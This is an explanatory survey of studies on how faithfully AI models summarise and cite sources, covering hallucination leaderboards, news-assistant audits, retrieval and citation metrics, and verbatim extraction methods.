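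These additions were not necessarily false. For example, Williams describes added explanations of how a drug works, which may be correct even though they are not in the trial record. Annotators disagree most about such cases, and this study had only one annotator, so it is unclear how much the result depends on that person's judgement.

An automatic score would have missed the problem. Williams used a small entailment model to compare every sentence of the 1,800 summaries with the trial record. Its scores correlated weakly with the annotator's overall ratings (0.30) and hardly at all with the ratings for unsupported claims (−0.06). A likely cause is that the model had to compare each sentence with a whole record, since the early entailment checks that Laban and colleagues examined also performed poorly on long inputs. Williams instead attributes the result to entailment models accepting any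 plausible claim that does not contradict the source. That explanation is less likely, because a properly working entailment model should give such a claim a low score.

### The Vectara leaderboard

Since 2023, Vectara has ranked models by how often they hallucinate. The best models' scores eventually became too close to tell apart, so in late 2025 Vectara replaced its 1,000 test articles with more than 7,700 new ones. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, including a technical manual on how an electronic device starts up.

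The models must summarise each article in at most a fifth of its length, using only the information in it. The prompt includes the instruction "Do not infer." Vectara's commercial version of HHEM then scores each summary, and the published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate at launch, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles and tended to be higher for long ones.

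Vectara does not explain why several of the strongest models did so badly, but differences in summary length could account for some of it. A single error fails a summary, so longer summaries have more chances to fail. Suppose two models each make an error in 1% of their sentences, and errors occur independently. If one writes four sentences per summary and the other writes 14, about 4% and 13% of their summaries will fail, respectively. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length, so readers can check for this.

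Stronger models may also draw more inferences. A detector has to pass or fail each one, including the disputed kind that Ding and colleagues found especially common in GPT-5's summaries. Small differences between models mean little because HHEM's rankings often differ from those of human annotators. Vectara also sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations. It keeps the articles private, which stops developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts.

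The rates on the new leaderboard are much higher than on the old one because the articles are harder, so a model whose rate rose did not necessarily get worse. Vectara also leaves refusals out of the calculation, which means a model could lower its rate by refusing to summarise difficult articles. To limit this, Vectara publishes the share of articles that each model summarised, and its list of the 25 best models includes only those that summarised at least 95%.

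### FACTS Grounding and system cards

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark, launched in December 2024, has 1,719 examples. Each combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens with a request, such as a question or a summarisation task, and an instruction to answer only from the document. Three LLM judges, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, first reject responses that do not properly answer the request, including refusals, and then reject those that the document does not fully support. Gemini 2.0 Flash led at launch with a score of 83.6%.

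The 16.4% failure rate in FACTS Grounding includes evasive answers as well as hallucinations, while Vectara's leaderboard excludes refusals. FACTS Grounding also uses more varied requests, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be compared. Tamber and colleagues address the second difference with another Vectara leaderboard, which uses FaithJudge and covers question answering and descriptions of structured data as well as summaries.

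System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, often report factual accuracy rather than faithfulness to a source. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (2025) reports that the model's reasoning version had a hallucination rate 65% lower than its predecessor, o3. OpenAI used a grading model with web access to count factual errors in answers to typical ChatGPT requests. A model could improve this much and still misreport a source, for example by adding real risks to a list meant to contain only the risks in a document.

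### News assistants

In February 2025 the BBC published a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Its journalists asked them 100 questions about the news and found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors. Among quotations attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article. One Gemini answer wrongly stated that the NHS, Britain's public health service, does not recommend vaping as a way to stop smoking.

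The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a larger study with the BBC that October. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from the same four assistants and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of the answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%.

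Only 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, so more than half of the answers counted in the 45% had none, although news reports often quoted the 45% as the share of answers that were wrong. The rest usually failed because of their sourcing, for example by reporting a story correctly but linking to the wrong article. Gemini did by far the worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of sourcing.

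Even the 20% doesn't measure how often summaries were unfaithful, because the assistants found their own sources and could give an out-of-date answer by faithfully reporting an old page. The figure helps someone decide whether to trust an assistant with the news, but it is weaker evidence of how a model would handle a document that the user supplies.

### Readers who have seen the original

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, found that a mistaken summary can change what people report having seen, so people who know a source may still miss mistakes in its summary. The summaries in the study described videos, so its error rates do not carry over to text, but the effect on readers may be more general.

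SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the study, in which researchers used two 25-second animated clips of a red car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. The clips were almost identical, except that one had a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarised each clip five times. The prompt asked for at least 300 words, with no speculation or invented facts.

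Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the 20 summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of the summaries added something not in the clip, such as extra vehicles. Asking for 300 words about a 25-second clip may have encouraged padding, but it does not explain why the models left out the main event.

In the second part of the study, 328 people watched one of the clips and returned one to two days later to read a summary of it. They then answered 12 two-choice questions about the clip. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% remembered the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong sign. Participants still remembered other details well. For example, 96.6% correctly said whether the scene took place by day or night.

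The researchers had edited the misleading summaries to swap the signs, so this part of the study did not measure the effect of the models' own mistakes. It does not show whether readers would forget a collision that the summary left out. Accurate summaries may also have refreshed people's memories, so some of the 39-point difference may reflect help from those summaries rather than harm from the misleading ones.

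*Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) describes the summaries as rewriting memory, but people who were unsure about the sign may instead have trusted the summary. Either way, a reviewer who relies on memory would probably approve the mistake. A doctor checking a summary of yesterday's consultation, or an official who read the case file last week, should therefore return to the record.

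Summaries can also change how people see the original text. *First Impressions* (2026), a paper on AI summaries in online shopping, cites an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which summaries led people to perceive polarised social media discussions as balanced.

### Comparing the rates

The figures below are all called error rates, but they are shares of different things.

| Source of the figure | Material | Grader | What the rate counts | Rate |
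|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesil Science, on Bodanki and colleagues | Hospital records | Trained or prompted software | Claims flagged as hallucinations | 11.8% |
| Williams | Clinical trial records | One annotator | Summaries with the lowest score for unsupported claims | At least 45% |
| Vectara | Articles | HHEM | Summaries flagged as hallucinations | 3.3% (lowest), 13.6% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| EBU and BBC | News questions | Journalists | Answers with any significant problem | 45% |
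| SmarterArticles, on Sim and colleagues | Short videos | Researchers | Summaries that omit the central event | 95% |

The lowest published rate, 1.47%, is the share of sentences that contained hallucinations, not the share of summaries. Williams cites it from a study by Asgari and colleagues (2025), in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from medical summaries. They rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning that these could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. If errors occurred independently, a summary of 20 sentences would have a 26% chance of containing at least one. The 1.47% rate therefore does not show that these summaries were more reliable than the ones Vectara tested.

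Models have clearly improved over the longer term. In 2020, the best system that Maynez and colleagues tested added or distorted something in about 73% of its one-sentence news summaries. The leading models on Vectara's list failed far less often, even with longer and harder articles. Differences in graders and definitions are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Progress since 2024 is harder to establish. The BBC's own results improved somewhat between its two tests, but error levels remained high. On Vectara's leaderboard, which tests every model with the same articles, prompt and detector, Gemini 3 Pro did worse than an older and much smaller Google model. Newer models also tended to overgeneralise more in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. A more capable model therefore does not necessarily summarise more faithfully, and its summaries need testing even if it does well in mathematics or programming.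 The newest models in these studies, ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, appear only in small human-graded samples, one of which covers videos, so their error rates on ordinary documents remain uncertain.

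## Retrieval and citations

AI tools that search the web, such as Google's AI summaries, usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved passages, usually with citations. Retrieval gives the model information that its weights lack, such as yesterday's news or a hospital's internal documents, and citations let the reader check the answer. RAG also adds several steps at which an answer can depart from its source.

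### From documents to an answer

Suppose a hospital keeps the model cards of many AI models, including the invented one, and a doctor asks how well that model handles French.

The software has already split the cards into passages. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) used passages of 100 words, because people can check short passages more easily and more of them fit into a prompt. Real model cards are much longer than the invented one, and a cut can fall anywhere. If it falls between S1 and S2, the second passage begins "It may underperform on text in other languages." That passage doesn't show which model "it" refers to, or that "other languages" means languages other than English.

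Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the question. The software then looks for the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1, the software calculates it by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this invented example uses two. The question's vector is (0.80, 0.60).

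| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| "The model performs well on French text", from another model's card | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| S2 | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 |
| S1 | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.60 |

If the software fetches the two closest passages, the language model receives S2 without S1, along with a statement about the wrong model. It might answer, "The model performs well on French text but may underperform in other languages." This answer combines statements about two different models. It also reverses the warning, because the "other languages" in S2 include French. Both citations would look right to a doctor who read only the two passages.

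Developers can reduce these errors by starting each passage with the title of its source page, as Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) do in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Here, the title would show that the first passage is about another model. Developers can also make the passages overlap, which would keep S1 and S2 together more often.

The developer must also decide how many passages to fetch. On one set of questions with several right answers each, Gao and colleagues found that the top five passages contained only 56.8% of the answers. Fetching more passages brings in more of the answers, but the model may not use them. A version of ChatGPT with room for 20 passages answered no better with 20 than with five. A request for all of a model's risks is particularly difficult. If the software does not fetch the passage that describes a risk, the language model never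 receives it, and readers cannot tell from the citations that it is missing. If the source is a single document that fits into the prompt, it is safer to supply all of it.

### When the passages do not settle the question

A passage can be relevant without containing the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if another passage mentions that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Similarly, S4 is sufficient to tell whether the developer evaluated the model on legal documents, but not whether the model handles them well.

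Applying the definition of sufficient text does not require knowing the right answer in advance, so software can do it while a system is running. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. The researchers then used it to sort questions from three collections by whether the retrieved text was sufficient. In one collection, whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4% came with insufficient text.

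Giving the models passages raised the share of correct answers overall, but it also made them less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of the questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is welcome, since the passages often contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient, and even when it was sufficient, they usually answered wrongly more often than they declined. Better retrieval alone would therefore not remove the errors. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may decline more appropriately.

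When the text provided was insufficient to answer the question, the leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time. They sometimes knew the answer from training, and sometimes guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. Joren and colleagues count these answers as successes, which is reasonable for general-knowledge questions. But if a model is asked to list the risks that a document names, a risk it adds from training or by guessing is an error.

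For this reason, the researchers withheld only the answers most likely to be wrong, rather than every answer based on insufficient text. To identify them, they trained a small statistical model to predict wrong answers from two signals, the sufficiency label and the language model's own estimate of its confidence. Among the answers given, the share that were correct rose by up to 2–10%, depending on the model and the questions. A system that must report only what a document contains could use the sufficiency label alone, though it would answer fewer questions.

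### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao and colleagues introduced two widely used scores for citations:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ all statements

citation precision = citations that contribute support ÷ all citations

To calculate recall, an entailment model checks whether all the passages cited for a statement, taken together, entail it. The statement scores 1 if they do, and 0 if they do not or if it has no citation. A citation counts towards precision only if its statement scored 1 and the citation is relevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not entail the statement by itself and the statement's other citations together do.

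Suppose that each sentence of the model card is a separate passage, and a system gives this three-sentence answer:

| Statement | Cited passages | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model was trained on English news and may underperform in other languages. | S1, S2 | Yes | S1, S2 |
| In the developer's test, 14 of 200 medical summaries contained a wrong dosage. | S3, S4 | Yes | S3 |
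| The model fails on legal documents. | S4 | No | None |

Citation recall is 2 out of 3, or 67%. Citation precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The first statement needs both its citations, since neither passage alone supports all of it. S4 adds no support to the second statement. S4 is about the same subject as the third statement but does not support its claim.

Neither score measures how much the answer leaves out. Gao and colleagues tested a system that returned the first two sentences of the top passage and cited that passage. Its citation scores were almost perfect, but it missed much of what the questions asked for. Citation scores, like claim precision, therefore need a separate measure of coverage.

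The entailment model also makes mistakes, and a developer who uses its scores to select answers can exploit those mistakes. In one test, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and the software kept the one with the highest citation recall. Recall as scored automatically rose from 75% to 84%, but recall as judged by people rose only from 75% to 79%.

Researchers use the same metric names for different calculations. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a benchmark in which citation precision includes citations that only partly support a claim. A citation can earn half credit if only the source's title is available. Two systems with the same citation precision may therefore differ considerably in how well their sources support their claims.

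### Citations added after the answer

Some systems write an answer first and then search for passages to cite. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory, then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. On a set of "how" and "why" questions, these answers scored higher for correctness than answers written from retrieved passages (18.6 against 12.0), but their citation recall was 15.5%, compared with 51.1%. Many of the statements were correct but did not resemble anything in the retrieved passages.

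A model that sees the passages before answering can still write a statement from memory and attach a plausible citation. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They call a citation faithful only if the passage supports the statement, as the word usually implies, and also influenced the model to write it. A reader who checks the passage cannot tell whether it influenced the answer.

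Researchers tested Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations, for post-rationalisation, which is citing a passage because it matches the answer rather than because the model used it. They had the model answer questions from Wikipedia passages, then copied a few words from each answer into a different passage and asked again. A model that cites the passage it used should have no reason to change its citation. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from an unrelated page, 57% when it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% when it had been cited for something else.

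Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control and found that the 55% figure is hard to interpret. A passage that the model already cites for another statement is likely to appear among its citations again whether or not anyone alters it. Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation only if it was attached to the same claim as before, and compared the results with those from passages without the copied words.

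The researchers tested a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, the citation moved to the passage with the copied words for 9–15% of claims. On a fourth set, which used web pages, the rate was 3%. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still available.

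This shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not how often ordinary citations are post-rationalised. The altered passage also contains part of the answer, so there is some reason to cite it. The large difference between the two studies' rates may come from the models, the scoring or the choice of copied words.

Training a model to find right answers did not improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited sources significantly better than the original model. The experiment could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points, but a large improvement is unlikely.

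A correct citation is useful to a reader who wants to know whether a document names a risk, even if the model wrote the statement from memory. But a model that relies on memory may misreport the next document if it contains unexpected facts, as LLaMA did with Argentina's World Cup wins.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google says AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are designed to show information supported by high-quality web results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that about one in nine claims in these summaries lacked support in the cited pages. Petrova (2026) reported the figure in November 2026 in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*.

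The researchers collected trending US searches for 40 days in March and April 2026 and ran 55,393 of them. Google showed an overview for 7,583. They saved each overview and the text of the pages it cited, then had the language model Grok 4.1 Fast split the overviews into claims and compare each claim with all the cited pages. This produced 98,020 verdicts:

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
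| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page supports it | 7.0% |

The last three add up to the reported 11.0%, or an average of 1.4 claims per overview, and 58% of overviews contained at least one.

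Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. The other two were too lenient. Grok was therefore probably quite accurate on the text it received, and the larger uncertainties are what that text included and which labels counted as support.

The true rate could be lower than 11%. The researchers could not collect the text of social media pages and videos, which many overviews cite. If those pages supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The figures on cited weather forecast pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved those pages.

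The rate of unsupported claims could also be higher, because the researchers counted "vague" claims as supported. One overview gave an end time of around 10:30 p.m. for the 2026 Oscars, but the cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony. A strict checker would reject this claim, and rejecting all the vague claims would raise the rate to 15.4%. A claim also passed if any of the cited pages supported it, and half the overviews cited eight pages or more, so a reader might have to search them all to find the support. About half of the searches concerned sport, so the average may not apply to other uses. Health claims were supported more often, at 94.8%.

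Google's choice of sources does not explain the errors. The overviews cited more credible websites, on average, than the ordinary results on the same page, but the credibility of the cited sites barely correlated with whether they supported the claims (0.045, where 0 means no correlation and 1 is perfect). Retrieval can supply missing knowledge and make a claim traceable, but the model still has to read the passages correctly and claim only what they support. The models in Niu and colleagues' RAGTruth corpus often failed to do this.

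### Research agents

A research agent is a system that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models in this role. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the cited page supported the claim in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases, as judged by a language model. A reader who sees that a cited page is on the right topic has therefore learned little about whether the claim is right.

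More searching made the citations less accurate. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The researchers suggest that the models confuse facts when they have to combine too many sources.

The scoring method probably makes the results look worse than they are. If a citation appeared at the end of a passage, the software also applied it to the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to cover. The software also scored each citation separately, so a sentence that needs two sources, like the first statement in the worked example, could fail twice.

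Results from other tests vary just as widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark, so differences in models and scoring probably explain much of the gap.

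*OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations that three models gave in answers to biomedical research questions. All the cited papers and trial records existed. They fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. In the remaining 15.9%, the model had cited the wrong paper. The citations would therefore score 37% if only full support counted, or 84% if partial support counted too. A partly supported claim may have lost a qualifier or gained a detail, so a list of risks needs the stricter count.

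*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source research systems to find where such errors begin. In each system, a searcher agent collects material, a researcher agent writes notes on it, and an orchestrator agent produces the final report. The study compared samples of each agent's output with the text that agent had received. The table shows the share of samples with a mistake, and a dash means that the study gives no figure.

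| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets copied from a document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several documents | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The rates for copied and written text are not directly comparable. Written text could fail because of unsupported content or missing or incomplete citations. A copied snippet could fail only if it had lost context it needed, as S2 does without S1. Even so, copying did not always lead to fewer mistakes, since MS-Agent's summaries of single documents had fewer than its snippets. The clearest difference is between working from one document and combining several. A language model made these judgements too, and its labels matched people's for 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

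Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and replaced the researcher's notes with snippets copied from the sources. These changes raised citation recall by 5% without making the reports worse in other ways. But when Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten snippets instead of five full passages, citation recall fell from 74% to 65% on one set of questions. Copied text may be better than a model's notes but worse than the full passage. Hirsch and colleagues' gain may have been small because the orchestrator still wrote the report in its own words, and 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator.

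## Building summaries from the source's own sentences

A research agent that works from copied snippets can still reword them. In a stricter design, the model only chooses which parts of the source to show, and ordinary software does the copying. Such a summary can't contain an invented gender stereotype or misreport 14 summaries as 14%, because no step produces new words. It can still leave out a risk or include a sentence that is misleading out of context.

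The model can indicate what the software should copy by returning sentence numbers, retyping quotations for the software to check, or marking spans in the text.

### Returning sentence numbers

A developer who wants the risks from a model card can use this procedure:

1. Code splits the card into sentences, numbers them from 1 to n and stores them.
2. The model receives the numbered sentences and an instruction to return the numbers of all those that state a risk or limitation, or an empty list if there are none.
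3. Code discards everything in the reply except whole numbers from 1 to n, and removes duplicates.
4. Code sorts the numbers and prints the stored sentences in that order, each with its number.

For the invented card, a good reply is "2, 3, 4, 5", and the code prints S2 to S5. If the model replies "2, 3, 9", step 3 removes the 9, because the card has only five sentences. It would also remove a comment about gender stereotypes from the reply. The code therefore prints only complete sentences, copied word for word from the source and in their original order.

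The procedure does not guarantee that the chosen sentences state risks, that the model has selected every sentence that does, or that the chosen sentences make sense without the text around them. The guarantee also covers only the text stored in step 1. Code that ends a sentence at every full stop would cut "approx. 7% of summaries" in two, and software that converts a PDF to text can lose a table or formula before the model receives it.

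Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, used sentence numbers in VerbatimRAG, their entry in a competition on answering questions about patient records. Google's open model Gemma 3 picked the relevant sentences and drafted a template for the answer, and code inserted the sentences into it. The inserted sentences were genuine, but annotators considered only 48% of the cited sentences essential, and the system missed 43% of all the essential ones.

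The template can also introduce errors, because a model writes it. In an example from the paper, three sentences from the record followed the template's opening words, "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:". One gave the reason for the operation, a ruptured aneurysm, but another was about the patient's wound healing well. That sentence was true, but the template falsely presented it as a reason for the operation that caused the wound. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that templates may contain inaccuracies. A developer can avoid this problem with a fixed heading such as "The record states:".

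The competition also limited answers to 75 words. When an answer was too long, the system had the model shorten it, so the final text was not always verbatim.

### Retyping quotations and checking them

A sentence number selects a whole sentence, even when the sentence is long and only half of it matters. The model can instead retype only the relevant words, and code can search the source for them.

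The search is necessary because models often copy text inaccurately. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tested whether models could quote parents' concerns exactly. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for 95% of its quotations and Llama 4 Maverick for 94%, but GPT-5.4 did so for only 47% and Gemini 3 Flash for 41%. Ignoring punctuation raised both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to 59%. Training a smaller model on exact quotations raised its rate from 25% to 81%. The test used only ten interviews, so the rates are rough, but they show that a strong model may still copy badly.

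Using another language model to check the quotations is a poor substitute for a search. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal passages in which the researchers had replaced the cited page with another page from the same case. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted a citation for a passage containing a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time, which a simple search would have shown. In about two thirds of all wrong acceptances, the models also wrote that the page "expressly states" or "directly supports" the point.

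The search has to be exact. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) instead calculates a similarity score and labels a quotation "exact" if the score is 0.8 or more:

similarity = 2 × matching characters ÷ total characters in both texts

If a model misquotes S5 as "We found evidence that it leaks personal data from its training set", only the word "no" is missing, so the similarity is 0.98 and the software counts the quotation as exact. The method can also reject perfect quotations, because it compares them with the whole passage. A quotation less than a third as long as the passage scores below 0.5 even when every character matches, and the software labels it "inaccurate". A sensible check can ignore differences in spacing, but not in words or digits.

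A developer must also decide what to do when a quotation fails the check. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) had code drop any span it couldn't find in the source. This keeps the summary faithful but leaves out material. At GPT-5.4's error rate in the interview test, it would remove more than half the quotations. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) reports that a model extracting facts from criminal-court opinions occasionally altered special characters and unusual legal terms, so the researchers used code to align its output with the original text. Alignment keeps more of the quotations, but it could select the wrong passage if the model has changed much of the wording.

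Software can also prevent mistakes while the model is writing. In constrained decoding, it lets the model produce only tokens that continue a passage in the source. Slobodkin and colleagues did this with a small model they trained themselves. Users of commercial chatbots cannot use this method or context-aware decoding.

Exact search and constrained decoding each guarantee that every quoted span occurs in the source. But a span may start or stop mid-sentence, which makes it easier to quote something out of context.

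### Marking spans with a small model

A small model can also extract text without generating any. It reads a question and a passage and gives each token a probability of being relevant. Code then copies the stretches where the probability exceeds a threshold. The output contains only source text, although here too a span can begin or end anywhere.

*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) applied VerbatimRAG to more than 114,000 papers on language technology. An extractor selects the parts of each retrieved passage that answer the query. To train a small extractor with 150 million weights, the researchers used Qwen 3.6, a much larger model, to label about 21,000 pairs of queries and passages.

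The researchers tested the extractors on 20 machine-written queries with five retrieved passages each. They judged 47 of the 100 passages relevant and highlighted 78 spans in them. The correct response to the other 53 was to extract nothing. The researchers did not measure how well annotators agreed, and they note that some judgements needed a specialist.

In the table, precision is the share of extracted words that the annotators had highlighted, and recall is the share of highlighted words that the system extracted. F1 combines the two. The last column shows coverage, which is the share of highlighted spans that the system extracted at least 80% of. Under the "paragraph" prompt, the system had to extract whole supporting passages, including sentences that introduce or interpret the answer.

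| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Spans at least 80% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on these papers | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% | 37.2% |
| Small model trained on several fields | 63.0% | 36.6% | 46.3% | 32.1% |
| GLM-5 | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7% | 34.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, paragraph prompt | 39.4% | 57.4% | 46.7% | 51.3% |
| Mistral Small, standard prompt | 40.4% | 56.0% | 46.9% | 39.7% |
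| Mistral Small, paragraph prompt | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6% | 65.4% |

The specialised small model had the best F1, higher even than the Qwen model that labelled its training data. It was better at returning nothing, leaving 60 passages empty, while Mistral with the paragraph prompt left 35.

The small model's lead is less secure than it looks in the table, because Recski and colleagues tried four thresholds on the same 100 pairs and reported the one with the best F1. At a threshold of 0.5, its F1 was 49.3%, barely above GLM-5's. The model is still attractive because it is cheap and runs on an ordinary processor.

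For a list of risks, recall matters more than F1 because a reader can skip an irrelevant sentence but can't notice a missing one. Mistral with the paragraph prompt would therefore be a better starting point than the small model, although it also missed more than a quarter of the highlighted words. Lists of risks may be easier or harder to extract than answers to these queries, so a developer would need to measure recall on their own documents.

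The paper's title calls the system "hallucination-free", which means that its words come from the source, but the answer can still be wrong. One query was for the number of downsampled training examples in hate speech detection. A retrieved passage described a hate speech dataset in detail but did not mention downsampling. The small model correctly extracted nothing, but some of the other models returned text about merging labels or the size of the dataset. A reader could easily mistake a figure in that text for the answer, even though it was copied accurately from the source.

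### How copied words can mislead

The span "it leaks personal data from its training set", which reverses S5 despite its perfect word overlap, also passes any exact search.

Measures of copying even favour this span. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, use two such measures, based on the fragments that an answer shares with its source:

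copy coverage = total words in copied fragments ÷ words in the answer

copy density = sum of the squared fragment lengths ÷ words in the answer

Squaring the lengths gives long fragments more weight than scattered words. The table compares the misleading span with a faithful summary of S1 and S2.

| Text | Fragment lengths | Copy coverage | Copy density |
|---|---|---|---|
| it leaks personal data from its training set | 8 | 8 ÷ 8 = 100% | 64 ÷ 8 = 8.0 |
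| The model was trained on English news and may underperform in other languages | 7, 2, 3 | 12 ÷ 13 = 92% | 62 ÷ 13 = 4.8 |

The unfaithful text scores higher on both measures. Copying only whole sentences would prevent this particular error, because S5 would arrive with its negation.

Even a whole sentence can lose its meaning when it is extracted without its context. For example, S2 refers to "other" languages that are identified in S1, so a summary that uses S2 alone has to edit it to make the reference clear.

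*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) measured how often such problems occurred in older systems. It checked 1,600 summaries for five kinds of error. The summaries came from 16 extractive systems, the earliest from 2004, which had each summarised the same 100 news articles.

| Error | What goes wrong | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "that" refers to something different from what it meant in the source | 3.9% |
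| Incomplete coreference | A word such as "it" refers to nothing, or could refer to several things | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | Copied pieces appear connected in a way that they were not in the source | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | A sentence that begins with "but", for example, lacks the one it responds to | 10.7% |
| Other misleading information | The selection gives a wrong impression in some other way | 4.9% |

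At least one of these errors appeared in 30.3% of the summaries. One article reported that most climbers fail to reach the summit of Everest, that climbers leave thousands of pounds of rubbish on the mountain, and "that's why" an Indian army team planned to collect it. One system copied the first and last of these statements but left out the one about rubbish, so the climbers' failure appeared to be the reason for the expedition. Another system, which copied fragments of sentences, placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", as if they had died collecting rubbish rather than trying to climb the mountain.

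The 30.3% makes extraction look worse than it was, because it includes less serious problems such as incomplete references and links, which mostly confuse readers rather than misinform them. Only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse break entailment, and together they affected at most 5% of the extractive summaries. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 30% of abstractive summaries from the same news collection were not entailed by their source. The gap is large, although the figures come from different studies and systems.

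The system with the fewest errors copied the first three sentences of each article, which were written to be read together. The two systems that selected whatever text best matched a human summary made the most errors. One of them copied fragments instead of sentences and produced the most false connections. Longer continuous passages are therefore safer, although a summary that kept only the model card's first three sentences would lose S4 and S5.

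Standard faithfulness measures mostly missed these problems, which makes sense because the source contains every sentence being checked. Two entailment-based measures correlated with the annotators' overall judgements at only 0.05 and 0.11, a question-based measure at 0.17, and BERTScore at 0.37. The researchers' own measure, ExtEval, reached 0.54 by detecting specific faults, such as a pronoun separated from the name it refers to or a "but" separated from the sentence before it. ExtEval also compares the summary's sentiment with the article's, but this part was only weakly related to whether people found a summary misleading.

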